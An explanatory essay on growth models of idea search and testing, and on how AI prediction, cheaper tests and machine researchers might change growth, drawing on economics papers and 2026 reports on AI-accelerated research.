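Neither the research share nor the cost of a draw appears in this formula. In Weitzman's own model, cheaper tests raise the growth rate permanently. With fishing out added, they bring only a one-time gain, though it can be large. With β = 2, cutting the cost of a draw to a tenth eventually makes people ten times as productive, compared with 3.2 times in Kortum's row. The gain is larger because the extra output pays for still more draws. If the population is constant, productivity rises only linearly.

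If the tail is thick enough that β is below 1, productivity in the combined model still reaches infinity in a finite time, even with a constant population and a fixed price per test. This happens because each increase in output pays for enough extra draws to make the next increase proportionally larger. The exponent for the values of new drugs, about 2/3, is below 1, but it describes what drugs are worth to their owners, not how much they improve on older ones.

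Tests often need researchers' time as well as equipment, so cheaper equipment helps much less than if equipment were the only expense. If a test takes $100,000 of equipment and $300,000 of researchers' time, making the equipment ten times cheaper lowers the total from $400,000 to $310,000. The same budget then pays for 29% more tests. In Kortum's model with β = 2, that would raise productivity by about 14%, whereas ten times as many tests would more than triple it.

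The number of researchers and the cost of testing can therefore both limit growth, while fishing out means each further improvement needs more researchers and more testing. A shortage of possible combinations doesn't seem to limit growth, given the billions of untried pairs in the patent data. It is less clear how much difference removing the other limits would make. Economists can see how growth responded as research effort rose many times over, but nobody has yet observed an economy in which every stage of testing became ten times cheaper.

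## What AI changes in choosing and testing combinations

AI could raise the hit rate by predicting which combinations will work, and it could make tests cheaper by running them in software or with robots. Doubling either the hit rate or the number of tests doubles the number of successes, but the hit rate can't exceed 1. If one test in 1,000 succeeds today, better prediction can raise the number of successes per test at most a thousandfold, and any further increase in successes has to come from more tests.

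### Finding needles in haystacks

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) uses a growth model to study the effects of better prediction. It considers AI tools that help researchers find existing knowledge and tools that predict which new combinations will be useful. BenchSci, an example of the first kind, searches millions of papers for compounds that work in experiments. Atomwise, an example of the second, makes predictions about drug molecules.

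In the model, the world has N ingredients and each researcher has access to N^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is a half, a researcher can draw on 100 ingredients out of 10,000, but only 1,000 out of a million. The share that one person can use falls as knowledge grows, which is the burden of knowledge. With N^φ ingredients, a researcher can form

C = 2^(N^φ)

combinations, and makes

a(C^θ − 1)/θ

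discoveries a year. Here a is a constant, and θ measures how well researchers can find the useful combinations among all the possible ones. If θ is 1, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of combinations, as they would with a constant hit rate. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches a × ln C, which is proportional to the number of ingredients the researcher knows. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to changing one part of a known design at a time, which gives a researcher only as many options as there are ingredients.

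The table shows yearly discoveries per researcher when a is 1.

| θ | With 20 known ingredients | With 40 known ingredients | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 30 | 150 | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 75 | 1,275 | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 2.1 million | 1,025 times |
| 1 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion | About a million times |

Better prediction raises θ, and the table shows that this also makes teamwork more valuable. Suppose two researchers each know 20 ingredients and have none in common. If θ is zero, they make 28 discoveries a year whether they work together or apart. If θ is 0.1, they make 60 apart and 150 together.

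### The assumption that prevents an explosion

With R researchers, some of whom duplicate each other's work, the stock of ideas grows according to

dN/dt = aR^λ(2^(θN^φ) − 1)/θ

As θ approaches zero, this becomes the semi-endogenous equation, so long-run growth is λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. AI can then affect growth by raising a, θ or φ. Raising a, which means more discoveries from the same knowledge, or θ, through better prediction of combinations, increases growth only for a time. Raising φ, through better tools for finding existing knowledge, increases growth permanently. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

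Surprisingly, a better way to search the literature matters more in the long run than a better way to find useful combinations. This is because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls to zero as N grows, since the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction to handle. They say this assumption appeals to them because it keeps the growth rate from rising without limit. If θ stayed at any value above zero, growth would eventually accelerate forever.

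The acceleration could come late, so a long slowdown in research is not evidence that θ is zero. For example, if the number of researchers is constant, φ is 0.5, θ is 0.01, and the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year when there are 10,000 ingredients, growth slows to 0.74% at about 53,000 ingredients because each researcher can use a shrinking share of what is known. Growth then rises to 1.24% at 250,000 ingredients and 10% at a million.

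For growth to stay steady, θ must also fall fast enough, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of ingredients each researcher knows. Suppose θ is 0.1 when a researcher knows 20 ingredients. If θ halves each time that number doubles, discoveries double too, and growth can be steady. If θ falls by only 30% each time, it still approaches zero, but successive doublings of the number of ingredients multiply discoveries by 2.8, 3.4, 4.4 and 6.7, and growth explodes. Like the theory of a falling hit rate, the model is weak because it depends on a particular rate of decline that nobody has measured.

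AI makes this gap more serious. Prediction gets harder as combinations multiply, but AI also gets better at prediction, and the model assumes that the added difficulty always outweighs the improvement. In the later *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) again consider only changes in a steady growth rate. They remark that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates in models of combinatorial search", and would regard even a rise from 2% to 4% as transformational.

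The 2018 model probably also overstates the effect of better access to knowledge. It allows only values of φ between 0 and 1, but Jones's estimate for the US economy is −2, which suggests that research gets harder for reasons beyond limited access. Raising φ from −2 to −1.9 would lift long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.34%.

### Ranking candidates before testing them

Researchers in the 2018 model make discoveries without paying for tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) adds costly testing. Researchers use theory, intuition or AI to estimate each combination's probability of success, then test the combinations in order, starting with the most probable. They stop when one succeeds, or when the next one's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

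Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $1 million, so a candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 1%. Scientists have 100 candidates with a 1.5% chance each, and all other candidates are below 1%. A new AI then shows that ten of the hundred have a 12% chance and the other 90 only 0.33%. The expected number of successes among the hundred is still 1.5, but the ten best candidates now account for 1.2 of them.

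| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates worth testing | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of finding one that works | 78% | 72% |
| Average number of tests | 52 | 6 |
| Expected profit | $26 million | $66 million |

The chance of success on this problem falls slightly because people now give up after ten failures, but they use far fewer tests. The 52 tests that one problem used to take now cover more than eight problems and produce about six successes. The AI therefore increases innovation here only if people have other problems to use the saved tests on.

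Better prediction can also lead people to run more tests. If 1,000 candidates each have a 0.5% chance of success, that may be too low to justify testing any of them. If an AI picks out 50 with a 5% chance, all 50 can become worth testing. In the multi-stage model in *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), better prediction can likewise raise or lower the demand for later tests.

Aiming for a higher hit rate can be a mistake. Suppose one candidate has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion and another has a 10% chance of being worth $100 million. Both are worth $10 million on average, but people should test the riskier one first, because a success would be valuable enough to end the search. Agrawal and colleagues take this result from a 1979 paper by Weitzman. An AI that ranked candidates only by their chance of success would put the safer one first, which would raise the hit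 rate but delay the largest discoveries. That delay would be harmful if only the best idea counts, as in the models of fishing out.

The speed of each test matters as well as its price. If each test takes five years, testing ten candidates one at a time could take 50 years, so people test them all at once. They then have to choose all ten before seeing any results, and they pay for ten tests instead of the six they would need on average if they stopped after the first success. When a test takes a day, they can test one candidate at a time and use each result to improve the next prediction.

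Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a field can settle into running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. It may stay with slow parallel tests even when fast sequential ones would be better, because switching requires investment in both prediction and testing. Better predictions and faster tests each make the other more worthwhile, so investing in only one may achieve little.

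### A hit rate 20 times higher

The benefit of ranking also depends on what happens to candidates that pass the early test. A hypothetical laboratory runs 10,000 early tests a year at $10,000 each. One test in 1,000 succeeds, and each success leads to a $100 million trial. One trial in ten leads to a product. An AI then raises the success rate of the early tests to one in 50.

| Case | Candidates found | Trials run | New products a year | Cost per product |
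|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 10 | 10 | 1 | $1.10 billion |
| Ranking, with money for every trial | 200 | 200 | 20 | $1.01 billion |
| Ranking, with room for 50 trials | 200 | 50 | 5 | $1.02 billion |
| Ranking, with the original budget | 11 | 11 | 1.1 | $1.01 billion |
| Original budget, and one trial in five succeeds | 11 | 11 | 2.2 | $0.50 billion |

With the same number of early tests, ranking produces 20 times as many products, but only if the laboratory spends 20 times as much on trials. On its original budget, the laboratory would cut its early tests to about 550, spend nearly everything on trials, and get 9% more products. If the AI could also predict which candidates would pass the trial, even doubling that pass rate would be worth far more than the 20-fold improvement in the early stage.

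If ideas get harder to find, even a 20-fold improvement at every stage and in every industry would bring only a one-time gain. People would eventually become about 4.5 times as productive in Kortum's model with a tail exponent of 2, but only about 4% more productive in Jones's model with 100 ingredients.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Testing takes the least effort in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard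 statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the logic.

Checking soon became even easier. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude and posted five days after the original. Six checking programs accepted it in a five-hour run. Other famous problems have been handled similarly. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results fully in Lean.

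A low hit rate matters much less when checks are this cheap. If producing and checking an attempt costs a dollar, one success in a million attempts costs $1 million. No laboratory that pays $10,000 per test could afford to fail so often. The check is already a computation, so there is no physical test for simulation to replace.

Human understanding is now the slow part. With help from several AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second version has 265 pages and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, so readers must rely on the Lean code for the missing steps. Mathematicians can use the theorem as an ingredient immediately, but the proof's methods will be harder to reuse until somebody explains them. People also have to check that a formal statement means what they intend. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann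 hypothesis, but a theorem about a new concept would need a fresh check.

AI's results in mathematics therefore show that it can find very rare successes when a test takes few resources and is conclusive. These results are weak evidence about economic growth, since a proof still has to be turned into a product and many theorems never lead to one.

### Software: quick to run, slow to review

A computer can also test whether a program runs, but people usually review new code before they add it to a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as the developer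 types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so releases per commit fell by more than half. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases.

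The estimated elasticity of substitution between the code from one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25. This low value means that more of one input does little to make up for too little of the other. If the two inputs initially count equally, doubling the code would raise a stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

That is a much tighter limit than the one in *AI in Science*, where Agrawal and colleagues divide research into choosing questions, forming ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They measure research productivity by multiplying one number for each stage, so becoming ten times better at design always makes research ten times as productive, however slow the tests are. They also warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back the whole process for a long time, which their formula doesn't capture. The software data fit this warning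 better than the formula.

Data from inside firms support the same explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The effects on coding are smaller than those found on GitHub, partly because the firms' averages include workers who rarely use the tools.

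Releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data exclude most software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

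Software can replace part of the slow stage. Automated tests already catch many errors, and AI could take over more of the reviewing or write code that needs less of it, so a limit set by human review may not last long. Whether people will want a program is harder to simulate, because that depends on what else they have and how they choose to spend their time.

### Molecules and materials

Researchers usually have to make a molecule before they can test it. An AI prediction can sometimes replace a measurement. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. But shape is only one of the things researchers need to know, and they still have to make a new protein to find out whether it does its job inside a living cell.

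Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in fields with plenty of data, such as parts of biology, than in fields like fundamental physics, where observations that conflict with existing theory are rare. Chemistry is in between. Researchers can in principle calculate a molecule's properties from known physics without making it, but accurate calculations take too much computing time to run on every possible molecule. They therefore use AI to choose which molecules to simulate, and simulation to choose which ones to make. Each step takes fewer resources than the next but is less reliable, so a promising molecule can still fail when researchers make it.

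Robots could speed up the last step, testing. In a *self-driving laboratory*, an AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. If each round takes a day instead of a month, the AI can learn from 365 rounds a year instead of 12. In 2023, the Canadian government funded such laboratories with one of the largest federal research grants in the country's history. Agrawal and colleagues use a model and examples to explain why fast rounds and good predictions should work well together, but they don't measure how many more useful materials these laboratories find.

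Robots won't remove all the delays. New materials have typically needed 10 to 20 years of research to reach the market. A material that works in a small sample must also be cheap to produce in bulk and last for years in use. A battery material, for example, has to survive thousands of charges. Engineers can speed up such tests with heat or heavy use, but only if the material wears out the same way it would under normal conditions. Simulation can replace these tests where people understand how a material fails. It is least useful for new kinds of material, because nobody has seen how they fail yet.

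### Trials in people

Clinical trials are among the slowest and most expensive tests. Some heads of AI companies nevertheless expect very fast progress in medicine. *AI in Science* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

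Faster design alone can't make drug development ten times as fast. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six years to test in people. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, and trials would still have to shrink to a year at most to make the whole process ten times as fast. Companies could run many more trials at once, which would increase the number of new drugs. But if each generation of drugs builds on the trial results of the last, six-year trials allow fewer than two generations a decade.

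Trials are slow partly because diseases develop slowly. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years, and they need enough patients that some will have heart attacks. They also need many patients to test safety. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An AI that chose better drugs would reduce the number of failed trials, but each successful drug would still need a trial of this size.

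Simulated patients could replace a trial only if researchers knew that the simulation predicted what happens in real patients. Scannell's work on animal and cell models suggests that establishing this is the hard part. AI might produce much better models, but researchers would have to check their predictions against real trials before relying on them. Old trials can provide some of that evidence, but mostly for kinds of drug that have already been tried. For a drug that works in a new way, the first reliable evidence would still come from real patients.

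A more modest change would be to find early signs that reliably predict patients' outcomes. If a blood test after six months could show whether a drug would prevent heart attacks over five years, a trial could be a tenth as long. Researchers would first have to follow patients for the full five years to confirm that the test works, but they could then use it for later drugs of the same kind. Progress would be slow at first and would come one disease at a time, because a sign that predicts heart attacks can't be used to predict the course of Alzheimer's.

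## What AI changes when it does the research itself

In the semi-endogenous equation, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. People can't speed that up much, because a new researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate. If AI could do research without people, companies could add AI researchers as fast as they could build and power computers. New ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI researchers. That would restart Kremer's loop between ideas and population, with machines in place of people.

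### A model of machine researchers

The model below is an original illustration, not one from the literature. Machines do all the work, including research and building more machines. Output is ZM, where Z is frontier productivity and M is the number of machines. A share s of output goes into new machines, each machine makes b draws a year, and machines never wear out:

dM/dt = sZM

dK/dt = bM

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dM/dK = sZ/b, which shows how many machines the economy has after K draws.

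With a Pareto tail, Z = K^(1/β). Integrating and substituting the result into the second equation gives, once K is large,

dK/dt = s × β/(β + 1) × K^(1 + 1/β)

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1/β. Because k is above zero for every β, growth always reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 2, each doubling of productivity takes four times as many draws as the last. But the number of machines grows eightfold with each doubling, so the next one takes half as long.

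With an exponential tail, and combinations tested one at a time, Z = ln K/θ. Doubling productivity now requires squaring the number of draws. The same steps give

dK/dt ≈ (s/θ) × K(ln K − 1)

so ln K, and with it productivity, grows at a rate close to s/θ. The number of machines grows at rate sZ, which keeps rising because Z does. Output therefore accelerates forever but is finite at every date.

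If there is a best possible idea, Z stops rising when machines get close to it. The number of machines then grows at a constant rate, and so does output.

The last case follows Jones's model, in which people learn the value of every combination of N ingredients. Productivity is then proportional to N even with an exponential tail. If Z = cN and each machine adds a ingredients a year, M is (sc/2a)N², and

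dN/dt = (sc/2)N²

This is the pairwise equation again, and it blows up. If machines have to test each combination separately, the second case applies instead.

In the examples below, total output grows by 4% a year at first.

| Distribution of ideas | Long-run growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail with β = 2 | Infinite at a definite date | 8% in year 50, infinite in year 100 |
| Exponential tail, one combination at a time | Rises without limit but never infinite | 4.4% in year 50, 4.8% in year 100, about 10% in year 500 |
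| Best possible idea is twice as good as today's | Constant | Settles at 6% |
| Exponential tail, all combinations of each new ingredient | Infinite at a definite date | 12% in year 50, infinite in year 75 |

The second row starts with 500 million past draws. The third assumes that 3 of the initial 4 percentage points come from adding machines.

Finite-time blow-up can be a long way off. With a Pareto tail, it comes after (β + 2)/g years, where g is the initial growth rate of output. At 4% growth, raising β from 2 to 10 delays it from year 100 to year 300. If automation first raised growth to 30%, it would come in year 13 with β = 2 and year 40 with β = 10.

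### Fishing out, obsolescence and the burden of knowledge

Fishing out continues in this model when AI does the research, since the chance of beating the record still falls as 1/K. But the number of machines can grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. With a Pareto tail and β = 2, a tenfold rise in productivity makes each draw a hundred times less likely to set a record, while the number of machines rises a thousandfold, so records arrive ten times as often.

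The burden of knowledge would be much lighter, because a company can train an AI once and copy it, while every human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning. An AI that knew a million ingredients could consider 500 billion pairs. People who check or use the results would still have to learn enough to understand them.

Ideas would probably become obsolete faster. If ideas age as newer ones appear, inventing ten times as fast makes them lose their usefulness in a tenth of the time. Delays in spreading ideas would then do more harm. At Caballero and Jaffe's obsolescence rate of 12% a year, an idea that takes 18 months to reach other inventors loses about 16% of its usefulness on the way. At ten times that rate, it would lose 83%. AI could prevent this by spreading ideas faster too, and it could also find old ideas that people have neglected because they can't keep up with the literature.

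The machines also go out of date. If a fifth of them had to be replaced each year, their number would grow only if investment added more than that. A constant loss rate like this could prevent takeoff, but once growth started, rising productivity would soon outpace it.

### An input that machines can't supply

Suppose each draw also requires a trial in people, and the number of trials grows by 1% a year. Extra machines then can't increase the number of draws. K grows by 1% a year, so with a Pareto tail and β = 2, productivity grows by 0.5% a year. If the number of trials never rose, productivity growth would fall towards zero, however many machines there were.

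Total output would still accelerate slowly, because machines could keep building machines. If their number grew by 3% a year at first, output growth would rise from 3.5% to about 5.4% over a century. The scarce input would limit output too only if it were also necessary for production. If every product needs human work in a fixed proportion, and the workforce grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% and output per person by 0.5%, the same semi-endogenous rate as without machine researchers.

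The result changes if machines can partly replace trials. Suppose quadrupling the number of machines doubles the draws researchers get from the same trials. Growth then reaches infinity even if the number of trials never rises. If the number of machines grows by 3% a year at first, this happens in year 200 instead of year 100. A scarce input therefore limits growth permanently only if machines are a poor substitute for it.

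### Weak links

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as a further stage of automation. They found that growth could become explosive if machines did all the work of producing goods and ideas, but that a few remaining human tasks could prevent this.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, developed the second point. They call tasks *weak links* if each is essential and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution between such tasks, ε, is below 1. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share S of costs, output would rise by a factor of

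(1/(1 − S))^(ε/(1 − ε))

The table shows how many times its old level output would reach.

| Share of costs automated | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all pay) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3, which implies that infinite productivity in half of all paid work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. Jones makes a similar point in an example quoted by Conversable Economist. Today's desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

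Past growth also fits this account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast. Growth depended on giving machines more of the tasks that people had been doing slowly.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, and no task remains for people, income becomes infinite around 2060. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.

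These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that gap falls to 0.1 points.

Forecasters also disagree about how soon automation will come. Bayesian Investor (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. The two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest, since growth explodes even in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything.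 They disagree about whether and when machines will reach that point.

### Returns to research

Davidson's 2021 report and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the economic case for explosive growth. Both define it as the world economy growing 30% a year, which would double output every two or three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) summarizes and disputes their argument.

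If AI can replace workers, people can accumulate nearly every input to production. Suppose that doubling these inputs raises output by a factor of 2^α with technology unchanged, where α is below 1 because land and other fixed inputs don't increase. Doubling the inputs also doubles research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that doubling research raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32. If α is 0.68, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 1.60 directly and by 1.25 through new ideas, so output doubles. If α is above 0.68, output more than doubles, and growth keeps accelerating.

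The machine model gives the same condition. If output is ZM^α instead of ZM, growth with a Pareto tail reaches infinity only if

α + 1/β > 1

With β = 2, growth explodes if the weight on fixed inputs (1 − α) is below a half. With β above 10, as most of the estimates Kortum reviewed imply, the weight must be below a tenth for growth to explode. With an exponential tail and combinations tested one at a time, any fixed input with a positive weight makes growth fall towards zero. Thin tails and scarce land can therefore together prevent an explosion that neither could prevent alone.

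The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return to research to fall from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. That is possible, since the 0.32 estimate comes from decades in which US research effort rose 23-fold, and machine researchers could raise effort by far more. But its essay offers no measurement of how fast the return would fall. If the return stayed near 0.32, the explosion would be hard to avoid.

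The essay also argues that productivity grows by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that US total factor productivity has risen roughly linearly over the past 130 years, with one break around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity. On this view, AI might produce another break and a faster linear rise, so the growth rate would jump and later fall. But if machines can build machines, linear progress can't prevent acceleration without a scarce input. In the model with no fixed inputs, the number of machines grows at rate sZ, which rises even when Z rises linearly.

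Demand is one possible limit. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that people have only 24 hours a day to consume things, and that they choose to pay for human service even where a machine would do. Cafés could already pour coffee automatically, but customers still pay for baristas, whose wages rise with everyone else's. This could limit how much people gain from extra output. It limits output itself less, because owners could keep investing in more machines, though the Foundation doubts they could do so for long without consumers to buy the products.

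Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year, as a precedent for very fast growth. In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation replies that China started from a much lower base and could copy technologies from richer countries, whereas a leading economy would have to invent its own. The foundation still expects AI to speed up science and growth dramatically, but not to sustain growth of 30% a year.

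### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for the loop in practice, because their AI systems help design better ones. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured the loop inside one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

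Using an index of benchmark scores, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

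Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result was higher than some specialists expected. For example, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power (compute) to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by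 the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner (fishing out), so Cotra puts the increase needed by now at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times. So far, AI has sped up research more than fishing out has slowed it.

Compute complicates the question of how much credit AI deserves. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress in methods is proportional to

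(labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

For progress in methods to rise 2.5 times, labour would have to increase about 5.3 times if compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times if compute increased by the same factor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not 80%. If he is right, further acceleration depends on how fast companies can obtain chips and electricity, which takes much longer than copying software.

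Even Greenblatt's formula may be optimistic, because it lets labour make up for missing compute. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding adds little if other research work is the bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and can't substitute for the rest of the work, even instant coding would at most double the amount of research.

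*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the strongest recent case for a rapid takeoff. They calculate from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

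They reached the 2027 date in several ways, including extrapolating from how well AI chooses experiments, how much staff say it raises their productivity, and what share of Anthropic's research tasks it performs. The results range from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI caused only half of a doubling in pace, it multiplied the pace by about 1.4, and the case for 2027 is weaker.

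The speed-up in AI research is evidence for the loop in the machine model, but AI research is an unusually favourable field because researchers can run most of their tests on computers. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. We can't infer from this evidence how fast AI would improve batteries or drugs, and US output per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

### Adoption

Even superhuman AI researchers would raise output only as fast as people put their ideas to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the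 papers.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials may limit the gains from faster drug discovery, but even a long-lasting bottleneck need not be permanent, so they ask how to speed up trials, for example by simulating them or changing how regulators work. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously without making growth explode. The comparison is weaker for AI that can do research, since neither electricity nor the internet could invent its own successor.

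In the machine model, if people take 20 years to put each new idea into production, growth can't reach infinity at any date. Today's ideas can't affect output for 20 years, so output must stay finite until then, and the same is true of every later 20-year period. But growth still accelerates. In the Pareto example, if productivity had been rising by 1% a year before the start, output growth in year 100 would be about 18% instead of infinite.

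The delay would also reduce productivity far more if growth were this fast. At 2% a year, an economy that lags 20 years behind the frontier is a third less productive than it could be. If frontier productivity grew by 20% a year, it would be 98% less productive, so firms would have a much stronger incentive to adopt new ideas sooner. A delay could keep growth steady only if it lengthened as research sped up, perhaps because people could no longer evaluate new products as fast as machines invented them.
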